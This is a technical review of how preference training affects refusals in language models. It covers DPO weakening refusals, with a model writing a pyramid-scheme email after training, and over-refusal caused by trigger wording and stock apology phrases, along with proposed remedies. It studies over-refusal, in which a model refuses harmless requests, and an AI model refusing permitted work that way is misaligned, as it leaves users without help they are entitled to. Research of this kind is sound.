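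Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both rates dropped similarly on the test prompts. Training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the change.

In over 70% of the preference pairs, both responses were refusals. One prompt asked for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's two responses declined in slightly different words, and both ended with "Is there something else I can help you with?" DPO rewarded one refusal and penalized the other, and after training the model wrote the email.

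The rejected response in the pyramid-scheme pair is entirely benign, and it was rejected only because a reward model scored another refusal slightly higher. In the leaked profile, a perfect penalty would fall on the address and spare the facts, but the pyramid-scheme refusal has no harmful part to penalize. Choosing different pairs can fix this problem, but targeting the penalty more precisely within the response can't.

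Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases. The drop with pairs of refusals is stronger evidence that the penalty has a side effect. In a pair of non-refusals, the chosen response complies with an unsafe request, so training rewards compliance directly, and refusals could fall even without a side effect.

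The drops were large partly because the learning rate was high. For each model, Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and used the largest one that still lowered the loss by the end of training. That rate was fifty times the one in their one-token experiments. They don't claim that such failures are universal, and they note that many developers have used DPO successfully.

### Choosing better pairs

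Their preferred remedy is to remove the pairs most likely to cause displacement. The CHES score from the previous section identifies them. To keep length from distorting it, Razin and colleagues divide each sum of hidden embeddings by the number of tokens. If $\bar h_w$ and $\bar h_l$ are the average hidden embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, the length-normalized score is

$$\overline{\text{CHES}}_x(y_w,y_l)=\langle\bar h_w,\bar h_l\rangle-\lVert\bar h_w\rVert^2.$$

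Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data, with no training. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than mixed pairs. Razin and colleagues kept only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs and compared the result with two alternatives. One added a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response. The other used "gold" pairs, in which the chosen response was a refusal and the rejected one was not. These pairs were taken from a range of other models and labelled by people.

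| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Chosen log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | falls sharply |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | does not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | rises more than with the likelihood term |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | does not fall |

Filtering produced more refusals than the likelihood term did, even though Razin and colleagues had tuned that term's weight to maximize the refusal rate. Training on the filtered data still made the chosen refusals much less likely, yet the models refused more often. Presumably much of the lost probability went to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign.

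Keeping 5% of the 370 pairs leaves about 18, less than a single batch. Keeping up to 15%, about 55 pairs, worked similarly well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. A rough calculation suggests that this is because a larger subset soon has to include pairs whose two responses are of the same type. If a model refuses a share $r$ of the time and both responses are refusals in a share $b$ of pairs, mixed pairs make up $2(r-b)$ of the data. That is less than 9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with $r=0.744$ and $b$ above 0.70, and less than 21% for Gemma-2B-IT. The estimate is approximate because the refusal rates come from responses sampled at a slightly lower temperature than the training pairs.

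Filtering to 18 pairs also cuts an epoch from about a dozen updates to about one, which by itself could limit the damage. Less training would not easily explain why refusals rose, but a developer who copies the method should also train on a random subset of the same size, to separate the effect of choosing pairs from the effect of training less. Razin and colleagues leave open whether CHES filtering helps in general instruction following, where discarding most of the data would do more harm.

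A refusal judge can have much of the same effect without hidden embeddings, if every pair whose two responses get the same label is discarded. Some safety methods already do half of this. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) describes SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that discards pairs with two unsafe responses and swaps the chosen and rejected responses when only the chosen one is unsafe. But SafeDPO keeps pairs with two safe responses, so it would have kept the two refusals about the pyramid scheme.

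Gold pairs avoid losing data because every prompt gets a clear contrast, but they require a supply of harmful answers and people to label them. The comparison also makes gold pairs look somewhat better than they are, because the gold runs used one-fifth the learning rate of the other runs.

An option that takes fewer resources is to sample more than two responses per prompt and pair a refusal with a non-refusal whenever both appear. Razin and colleagues suggest selecting distinct pairs from a larger pool, possibly written by several models, as future work. A prompt that the model refuses every time would yield no pair, but training is also least needed on such prompts.

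### Supporting the chosen response

If the pairs can't change, the loss can. The likelihood term in the comparison above is the ordinary objective for learning a text, applied to the chosen response:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

The chosen response's gradient now has the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)+\alpha$, and the rejected one keeps $-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, object that the $\alpha$ term easily dominates. With the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the first step rewards the chosen response with weight 1.05 and penalizes the rejected one with weight 0.05. As the model learns to separate the two, the preference term shrinks towards zero while $\alpha$ stays fixed, so late training mostly imitates the chosen responses. In a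 small example, Cho and colleagues found that $\alpha$ values of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, 1 did, and 10 moved the model far from its reference. The best value also differs between models, since Razin and colleagues ended up with 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds support only when the chosen response needs it:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPOP}}=-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\kappa\max(0,-\hat r_w)\big)\Big].$$

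While the chosen response is at least as probable as under the reference model, the extra term is zero and the loss is plain DPO. Once it drops below that level, its gradient counts $1+\kappa$ times as much as the rejected one. The entanglement condition from the previous section then becomes

$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\le(1+\kappa)\lVert g_w\rVert^2.$$

In the earlier two-parameter example, where the inner product was 1.5 and the squared norms were 1 and 4, a weight $\kappa$ of 0.5 is enough to stop the chosen response's probability from falling. Above about 1.7, the probability of the rejected response as a whole starts to rise while the extra term is active. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used weights from 5 to 500. At those weights, the term acts almost like a hard floor on the chosen response's probability.

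Cho and colleagues argue that DPO-Positive doesn't remove the underlying fault, because driving the rejected response's probability to zero still minimizes the loss, however probable the chosen response is. Their criticism concerns the loss's minimum, and the flaw need not show up in practice, since DPO-Positive did raise the chosen response's probability in Yuan and colleagues' summarization runs.

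Their own alternative, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability in the loss with a mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\mu\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\mu)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x),$$

where $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1. The mixture can't fall below $(1-\mu)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, so further suppression eventually earns nothing. If training uses a single pair and the loss falls at every step, the chosen response also keeps at least a share $1-\mu$ of its original probability. Real training mixes many pairs, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

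The mixture multiplies the penalty on the rejected response by $\mu\,\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{mix}}$. With $\mu=0.5$, this factor starts at 50% and falls to 9% once the response has a tenth of its original probability. That is a drop of only 2.3 in the log-probability of the whole response, and DPO often lowers the log-probability of rejected responses by ten times as much. The penalty may therefore fade quite early, before the model has learned much from a harmful answer.

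Suan, the method of Cherednichenko and Klypa, holds both responses near the reference model. It adds a pull on each response $y$ with the coefficient

$$\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)-\frac12,$$

multiplied by a weight. This number is negative when the response has become less probable, and gradient descent then raises the response again. Because it always stays between −½ and ½, the pull can't grow until it dominates training. The preference part of the loss also shrinks on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

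The evaluation of Suan covers eight model families and measures safety directly, which is rare among these methods. Cherednichenko and Klypa took models without earlier chat training, taught them to follow instructions, and then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences. DPO and SafeDPO made the models safest against harmful prompts, but the models also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. Suan made them nearly as safe as DPO did, without those drawbacks. On Gemma-2, DPO and SafeDPO greatly reduced the probability of the chosen responses, but Suan did not. The comparison slightly favors Suan because its settings were tuned for these tests, while the other methods used published defaults.

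DPO weakened refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but here it produced too many. The starting models and the pairs both differ, and the pairs are the more obvious explanation. When the pairs are sampled from a model that already refuses, DPO trains the model against its own refusals. This comparison doesn't show whether the falling probability of chosen responses also causes over-refusal.

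### Easing off when the rejected response is already unlikely

The remaining remedies target the squeezing effect by avoiding heavy penalties on unlikely text. The most direct is to sample the rejected responses from the current model. Ren and Sutherland use the squeezing effect to explain why preference training on a model's own responses often works better than training on a fixed dataset. The benefit fades during training because DPO makes the responses sampled at the start unlikely. Maintaining it requires generating and labelling new responses throughout.

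However, sampling from the current model does not protect refusals. Razin and colleagues sampled their pairs this way, from the initial model, and got the two-refusal pairs that did the damage. The rejected response in a pair needs to be both likely under the model and worse than the chosen one, and fresh sampling only helps with the first.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy, fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, makes the model slightly worse at first. Before any DPO, it won 47% of comparisons with a normally prepared model, whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After two epochs of DPO, it won 65% according to ChatGPT and 52% according to Claude, and its lead peaked after four epochs. In safety training, the same method would first teach the model to write harmful answers and then rely on DPO to remove them, which seems unwise unless the rejected answers are merely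 mediocre.

Gate-DPO, the method that *Gradient-Gated DPO* introduced in May 2026, leaves the data alone and weakens the penalty once a rejected response has become improbable. For each rejected response it computes the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

$$s=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,\,y_{l,<t})\Big),$$

and turns it into a gate between 0 and 1:

$$g=\sigma\big(a\,(s-s_0)\big),\qquad a=50,\quad s_0=0.10.$$

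The gate then scales the rejected term in the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-g\,\hat r_l)$. Training treats $g$ as a constant, so it can't lower the loss by changing $g$. At an average token probability of 0.2, the gate is 0.99 and the loss is almost plain DPO. At 0.1 the gate is 0.5, at 0.05 it is 0.08, and it never falls below 0.007. A second version replaces the average with the tenth percentile of the response's token probabilities, to catch a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise ordinary response. With the default settings, its gate never falls below 0.44.

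Gating helps the chosen response by weakening the part of the penalty that spills over onto it and by slowing the growth of the gap between the two responses in the loss. Under plain DPO, when the rejected response's probability collapses, the gap becomes so large that learning stops for both responses. With a gate, the loss keeps rewarding the chosen response for longer.

The main experiment trained Pythia-410M on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. It measured how much the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grew, and how the log-probabilities of chosen responses and of unrelated text changed.

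| Method | Gap | Chosen responses | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on both responses | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, average probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

DPO achieved its large gap while lowering the probability of nearly everything else. Fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO partly protected unrelated text but not the chosen responses. Gate-DPO protected both much better, though Cal-DPO, an older method that pulls each response's reward towards a fixed target, came close without a gate. With gating, chosen responses became more probable in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, and computation increased by less than 5%.

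There is much less evidence that this improves the model's answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers to only 30 prompts, choosing the one closer to a reference, and the gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time. At this scale, both the gated and the ordinary models often got stuck in repetitive loops, and the paper leaves safety evaluation to future work. In some LLaMA-7B runs, the rejected responses became slightly more probable than before training because the weakened penalty no longer outweighed the upward pull from the chosen responses. This is a serious side effect when the rejected response is a harmful answer.

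Gate-DPO would probably not have protected the refusals in the SORRY-Bench experiment. The models had just sampled them, so their tokens were likely and the gate would have been open, leaving the penalty in place. The gate would halve the penalty on a 40-token refusal only after the average token probability fell to 0.1, and by then the model would almost never write that refusal. The gate would also stay open for the profile containing the address, whose tokens average about 0.8 under the probabilities assumed earlier. Even when the gate closes, it weakens the penalty on the address as much as the penalty on the facts.

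Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, had already used nearly the same technique for models that handle images and text. Their "cooling weight" also scales the rejected term by a logistic function of the response's average token log-probability, and they combine it with responses sampled from the current model. On COCO, an image-captioning benchmark, their full method scored 142.6 on a standard quality measure, against 136.9 for DPO. The full method also includes a gentler round of fine-tuning beforehand, but in their ablations the cooling weight appeared to be the main source of the gains.

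Another approach is to change the optimizer. Luo and colleagues adapt sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each update at slightly perturbed parameters to steer training away from sharply curved regions of the loss. They perturb only the output layer, which adds very little computational overhead. The method improved DPO on three models with up to 7 billion parameters and can be combined with other variants of the loss.

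Better preference pairs may be worth trying before a new loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after a correction for multiple tests. Some variants may still work for refusals, but a better log-probability curve is weak evidence that the model will be better.

### What to track and when to act

A developer can catch the SORRY-Bench problem before training by running a refusal judge on both responses in each pair. If many pairs contain two refusals, the developer should remove them or sample more responses. The length-normalized CHES score can then rank the remaining pairs and flag those whose responses the judge labels differently but the model represents similarly.

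During training, four measurements on a fixed set of held-out prompts separate the main failures:

- the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, compared with the reference model;
- the log-probabilities of unrelated text and of rephrased chosen responses, which training never uses;
- the log-likelihood of the greedy response, which rises quickly under squeezing;
- the refusal rate in freshly sampled answers, for unsafe and for harmless requests.

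Zhang and colleagues use such log-probability changes to decide when to stop training and to diagnose failures. The checks should be frequent in a short run. The SORRY-Bench runs lasted about a dozen updates, and the swing to "Yes" in OLMo-1B appeared and disappeared within 25 steps.

The table below combines these findings into rules of thumb. Individual studies support the separate steps, but none tested the whole procedure.

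| Pattern | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses fewer unsafe requests, and many pairs contain two refusals | The penalty falls on refusing itself | Remove those pairs, or sample until one response refuses and one complies |
| The model refuses fewer unsafe requests although the pairs are mixed, and chosen refusals lose probability | The chosen and rejected gradients overlap | Add a chosen-likelihood term or use DPO-Positive |
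| Chosen refusals lose probability, but the refusal rate holds or rises | Probability is moving to other refusals | Read sampled answers before changing anything |
| Rejected responses are very unlikely, unrelated text is falling and the greedy response is rising | Squeezing | Stop earlier, sample new pairs or use a gate |
| Chosen and rejected responses both gain probability | The penalty is too weak | Lower the likelihood weight or the gate's threshold $s_0$ |

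If the model starts refusing more harmless requests, none of these rows applies directly, because the cause may lie outside the penalty. Whatever the problem, it helps to change one thing at a time and keep the learning rate and number of updates the same across runs. Otherwise, a fix may seem to work only because the model trained less.

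## Finding out what causes over-refusal

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse when someone asks for a profile of a colleague that includes her home address. Afterwards the model also refuses to write a profile for the company newsletter. At least three parts of the training could be responsible:

- The penalty on the rejected answer may have spread. That answer complied, so it probably opened with words like "Here is a profile of", which the newsletter profile needs too.
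- The reward for the refusal may have spread. Both requests contain "write a profile of my colleague", and training made a refusal more likely after those words.
- The refusals may share a stock phrase. If hundreds of training examples begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't", that opening can become likely after almost any prompt.

Of the possible causes of over-refusal, only a penalty that spreads beyond the rejected responses involves a negative gradient. Supervised refusal training has no rejected responses, so it shows how much over-refusal can arise without a negative gradient.

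### Over-refusal without any penalty

Safety training can make a model refuse many harmless prompts. *R1-ACT* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family complied with only 66.8% of harmless prompts after safety training on a dataset called STAR-1. A smaller model from the same family complied with 98.8% before any safety training.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 harmful instructions, each with reasoning about a written safety policy and a final answer. They used this dataset, which contains no rejected responses, for five epochs of ordinary supervised training. Every instruction was harmful, so the data had no examples where caution was unnecessary.

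Adding harmless data doesn't always confine the caution to harmful prompts. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon et al., 2025) trains models to begin their reasoning about harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first". The safety loss covers only those eight tokens, so the training data contain no refusals. After training on a balanced mixture of harmful prompts and mathematics, an 8B model still produced the safety phrase an average of 0.22 times per mathematics problem, compared with 1.71 times per prompt on a benchmark of harmful prompts.

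Supervised safety training doesn't always have this effect. *R1-ACT* also tested the 7B model after training on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, another supervised dataset, and the model complied with 98.4% of harmless prompts. But it had hardly learned to refuse, which makes low over-refusal easy to achieve. It gave unsafe answers to about two thirds of the harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the version trained on STAR-1.

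### Harmless wording in harmful prompts

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. If GPT-4o would not answer its own rewrite, they repeated the rewriting step. They call the remaining harmless wording a *refusal trigger*.

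They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses, on a mixture of refusals to the harmful prompts and helpful answers to ordinary ones. The refusals carried a fifth of the weight in the loss. Training raised the model's refusal rate on the triggers from 3.6% to 71.4%. The rate was still 70.6% when GPT-4o reworded the triggers without changing their content. It fell to 64.3% when GPT-4o could drop one element, such as an object or an action, and to 45.4% when it could drop any number of elements. Refusals therefore seem to depend on how much content a prompt shares with the harmful training prompts.

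When Xue and colleagues trained on refusals alone, the model refused every trigger and 96.4% of the loosest rewrites. Because it was refusing nearly everything, we can learn little from this result about the effect of particular wording.

Their remedy is to train the model to answer the triggers. They replaced about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 248 examples built from triggers. The table gives the results for the uncensored Llama 3 as percentages of prompts.

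| Measurement | Before training | Refusals plus Alpaca | Refusals plus triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: everyday questions (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refused: harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| Refused: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refused: hard over-refusal prompts (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Not refused: harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

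The triggers greatly reduced over-refusal but made the model somewhat less safe. They did not restore the original behaviour, although the paper's text describes refusals as falling below the starting level. The refusal counts come from a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss evasive answers.

The mathematics row is hard to explain by shared wording alone, because school word problems have little in common with requests for help with a burglary. The model may have learned to recognize the style of Alpaca prompts and refuse anything else. Xue and colleagues found better evidence that wording matters when they built the helpful examples from the looser rewrites. Harmless examples helped much more when they closely matched the harmful ones. Refusals of everyday questions rose from 21.1% to 54.6% when the rewrites dropped one element, and to 60.3% when they could drop any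 number, about the same as with Alpaca.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) supports this with a dataset of harmless prompts in dangerous-looking language. In one family of runs, adding it to refusal-only training reduced both the rate of unsafe responses and over-refusal on XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts look dangerous. For Qwen3-8B, replacing helpful answers from SafeChain with verified answers that the model had written itself cut over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2% in one training setup and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, but modestly increased unsafe responses.

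### Similar prompts, similar gradients

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* looks for the cause inside the model. It applies the idea behind gradient entanglement to two prompts instead of two responses. Let $z(x)$ be the model's scores for every possible first token of its answer to prompt $x$. The matrix

$$K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

describes how a training step on $x$ changes the scores after another prompt $x'$. The paper measures the size of this matrix relative to $K(x',x')$, the effect of training on $x'$ itself. It considers only the first token because that token largely settles whether a refusal follows.

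The measurements compared 25 toxic prompts, 25 ordinary ones and 25 that only seemed toxic, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. During supervised refusal training, the similarity between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was high and barely changed, so refusals learned on the toxic prompts could keep carrying over to the seemingly toxic ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% even for ordinary prompts in the early and middle phases of training.

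These similarity figures are based on the size of a matrix, which has no sign, so they show how strongly one prompt affects another but not whether it makes refusal more likely. The toxic and seemingly toxic prompts both came from XSTest, which pairs many of its harmless prompts with similarly worded harmful ones, so some of their similarity comes from the dataset's design. Seemingly toxic prompts were also more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to one another, and the paper doesn't explain why.

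The remedy gives stronger evidence because it changes the similarity and leaves the refusal training alone. In *contrastive refinement*, an extra stage before refusal training teaches the model to represent toxic and seemingly toxic prompts differently. The loss acts on the model's activations at a middle layer. It pulls together prompts of the same type and pushes apart prompts of different types, with the strongest push on pairs that the model finds hardest to distinguish. The later layers stay frozen. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that

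$$\lVert K(x',x)\rVert_F\le c\,h_{x'}^{\top}Q\,h_x+\Delta,$$

where $h_x$ and $h_{x'}$ are the two prompts' activations at that layer, $c$ is a constant, $Q$ is a fixed weighting matrix and $\Delta$ is a small error. Pushing the activations apart lowers the right-hand side and so limits how much one prompt can affect the other. The guarantee covers the contrastive stage, not the refusal training that comes after it.

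The stage used 250 seemingly toxic prompts from XSTest and 500 toxic ones from another dataset. Ordinary refusal training followed, with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with safe responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmless prompts that the model answered changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Refusal training only | Same 250 prompts added to the training data | Contrastive refinement first |
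|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| CoCoNot | 87% | 89% | 96% |
| OKTest | 87% | 85% | 94% |
| PHTest | 80% | 83% | 91% |

The model responded safely to 95% of harmful prompts with refusal training only and 94% with refinement. Its XSTest score also improved, from 66% to 93%, but the XSTest prompts were part of the training. The refusal data were the same with and without refinement, so the difference must come from how the model represented the prompts beforehand.

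Llama-3-8B also improved, from 59% to 85% on OR-Bench, but lost some general ability. Its accuracy fell from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA and from 56% to 51% on ARC-Challenge, two sets of science questions. A judge model preferred its answers to those of the ordinarily trained model 46% of the time.

### Stock refusal phrases

Most refusals in the data used for these experiments open with the same few words. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated that opening from the explanation after it by making three versions of each safe response to 256 harmful prompts. One version kept only the refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", one kept only the rationale, which explains why the request is dangerous or illegal, and one kept both, with the statement first. They added 1,024 ordinary Alpaca examples and trained four base models, which had no earlier chat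 training, on each version. The table shows how often each model answered the harmless prompts in XSTest and OKTest.

| Model | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 52% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 47% | 71% |

Removing the statement made every model more helpful, and none complied with more than 6% of the prompts on either of two benchmarks of harmful prompts. On one of these, Llama and Mistral each complied with 6% of prompts when trained on the rationale alone, compared with 2% and 0% respectively when trained on both the rationale and the statement. When GPT-5.1 judged the same kind of test, the differences were at most three percentage points and did not consistently favor either training method. On four harder benchmarks, which include attempts to trick the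 model into complying, training on the rationale alone was about as safe as training on both parts.

Response length doesn't explain the gain. Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, which made it about as long as a refusal statement, and most of the benefit remained. The pattern also held for models from 2 to 72 billion parameters and for safety datasets of up to 2,048 examples.

For Llama, moving the refusal statement from the beginning to the end of the response raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 40% to 56%. Using 15 differently worded statements at the beginning gave 55%. Surprisingly, when Kim and Kim replaced the refusal statement with "Thank you for asking!", which is not a refusal, the share was only 45%. Only the safety examples began with that phrase, so it could mark the start of a safety response just as an apology does.

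A repeated opening is also easy to learn, because hundreds of examples raise the probability of the same first token and their gradients add up. Rationales begin with words that depend on the request, such as "Counterfeiting money", so their gradients have less in common. Consistent with this explanation, Kim and Kim also found that Llama answered 75% of harmless prompts when trained on rationales that named the requested action, compared with 63% when the rationales referred only to "this kind of behavior".

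To test whether models associate a stock refusal statement with particular words, the researchers added the statement only to training responses whose prompts contained one chosen keyword. They repeated this for five keywords and tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per keyword. With "shoot" as the keyword, the share of harmless "shoot" prompts answered fell from 88% to 72%, and with "steal" it fell from 64% to 52%. The largest drop was for "money", from 60% to 36%, but that share also fell to 42% when the statement was attached to any of the other four words, so only the last six points, or three prompts, are specific to the keyword. The stock statement therefore spreads to harmless prompts, and shared wording partly determines which ones.

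Kim and Kim saw the same pattern without training, when they placed example answers in the prompt. Llama answered 83% of harmless prompts after seeing rationale-only examples and 59% after seeing examples with both parts. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so neither rewards nor penalties can explain the difference.

The most extreme result comes from training reasoning models on a fixed passage of thinking followed by a refusal. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of harmless XSTest prompts after this training. The training dictates both the reasoning and the decision to refuse, so the result doesn't show which contributes more to over-refusal.

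### Whether the penalty adds to the problem

Preference training combines these rewards with a penalty on the compliant answer, and both can favour refusal from the first token. Suppose a model can start its answer only with "Sorry", which has probability $q$, or "Here", which has probability $1-q$. A step of size $\epsilon$ that rewards "Sorry" raises its score relative to that of "Here" by $2\epsilon(1-q)$, and a step of the same size that penalizes "Here" raises it by $2\epsilon q$. Since both steps make "Sorry" more likely, we can't tell from a rise in refusals alone which one caused it.

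The pushes from the reward and the penalty change in size during training. The reward accounts for nine tenths of the combined push when the model refuses 10% of the time, and the penalty accounts for nine tenths when it refuses 90% of the time. If the penalty contributes to over-refusal, this example suggests that it would do so mostly after the model has learned to refuse. In DPO, by contrast, the two have equal coefficients.

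Experiments with preference training have had conflicting results. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's comparison, DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF made models refuse more harmless requests. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) found that DPO reduced such refusals when they used a Hausa translation of part of the same dataset. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supervised training on 3,000 examples and then DPO. The model's refusal rate on harmless Hausa prompts rose from 9.6% to 40.5% after supervised training and fell to 11.0% after DPO.

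Lemofouet and colleagues' results suggest that DPO largely undid the supervised training, though they conclude that it taught the model when to refuse. A judge model rated 94–95% of the DPO models' responses to harmful prompts as low quality, almost the same as the 96.2% for the original model, which could barely write Hausa. Asked what a Hausa millet dish was, the original model and both DPO models answered in Chinese, while the supervised models at least answered in Hausa. The judge also counted every model as refusing 100% of harmful requests, including models that had produced incoherent text about the subject. DPO can weaken even the refusals it is meant to strengthen, so a fall in refusals after DPO is not surprising.

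The Hausa result still counts against the idea that penalizing compliant answers always increases over-refusal. So does a reinforcement learning experiment by Xue and colleagues. They started from the same uncensored Llama 3 and used Alpaca as the harmless data, but rewarded or penalized the model's own answers based on an automatic safety check. The model then refused 6.7% of everyday questions and no mathematics problems, compared with 57.2% and 95.8% after supervised training. It was also less safe than the supervised model, and it still refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the penalty's effect, but it does show that adding penalties doesn't have to make over-refusal worse.

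Penalizing helpful wording in rejected answers could plausibly cause over-refusal, but none of the studies cited here isolates that effect by changing only the negative term and measuring refusals of harmless requests. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same pairs for the same number of updates and switch off the rejected response's gradient in one copy, as in the four-arm comparison described later. Until a developer has run such a test, it makes more sense to start with the prompts and the stock phrases, where changes to the training data have already reduced over-refusal.

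### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

Reasoning models offer another place to intervene because their responses consist of reasoning followed by an answer. When the whole response gets a single reward, the penalty for an unsafe answer also discourages any sound reasoning that came before it.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, give the two parts separate rewards. They argue that a model needs to explore the harmful reading of an ambiguous request to tell it from the harmless one. In the profile example, the model might first work out how it would find the address, then recognize the problem and write the profile without it. On harmful prompts, their rewards for the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ are

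$$r_h(z)=\min\big(m(z),\,0.3\big),\qquad r_s(y)=1-m(y),$$

where $m$ is the highest harmfulness score that a moderation model gives the text, between 0 and 1. The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive for more extreme reasoning. Harmless prompts have a single reward for helpfulness, which discourages the model from refusing everything. Training uses GRPO with groups of eight responses and calculates one advantage for the reasoning tokens and another for the answer tokens.

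Applying the sum of the two rewards to the whole response didn't work well. Answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Kim and Kumar then skipped responses whose answers were already fully safe. This made the reasoning less harmful, the reverse of what they wanted, because safe reasoning and safe answers tend to occur together. With separate advantages, both rewards improved and training remained stable.

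The final model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts. A model trained with the answer reward alone scored 0.892, and one trained with the summed reward scored 0.910. The comparison with the summed reward comes closest to testing the separate advantages, and the gain there is small. The measure is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, which gives uneven rates a higher score than even ones with the same average. Rates of 100% and 80%, for example, score higher than two rates of 90%. The combined scores therefore don't show how much of the gain came from less over-refusal.

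SEAR also gave safer answers when Kim and Kumar replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. On one benchmark its answers had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model trained on the answer reward alone. But the method deliberately trains a model to write harmful reasoning, which is a risk wherever users can read it. The separate rewards also protect only the reasoning, so if the final answer leaks an address, the penalty still applies to the public facts in that answer.

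## Building pairs that differ only in the fault

Safety datasets often pair two separately written answers. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains on safe and rejected responses that share only the harmful request. With such a pair, DPO penalizes every word of the rejected response. A *contrastive pair* is two responses built to differ mainly in the fault that training should remove. If both begin with the same text, DPO does not directly penalize that text.

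### Why a shared opening cancels

Suppose both responses begin with the text $p$, after which the chosen response continues with $a$ and the rejected one with $b$. The log-probability of each response is then a sum of two parts, and the difference between them is

$$\big[\log\pi_\theta(p\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,p)\big]-\big[\log\pi_\theta(p\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(b\mid x,p)\big].$$

The terms for $p$ are identical, so they cancel. The same happens for the reference model, so the DPO loss is the same as if $p$ were part of the prompt. This holds at every step of training.

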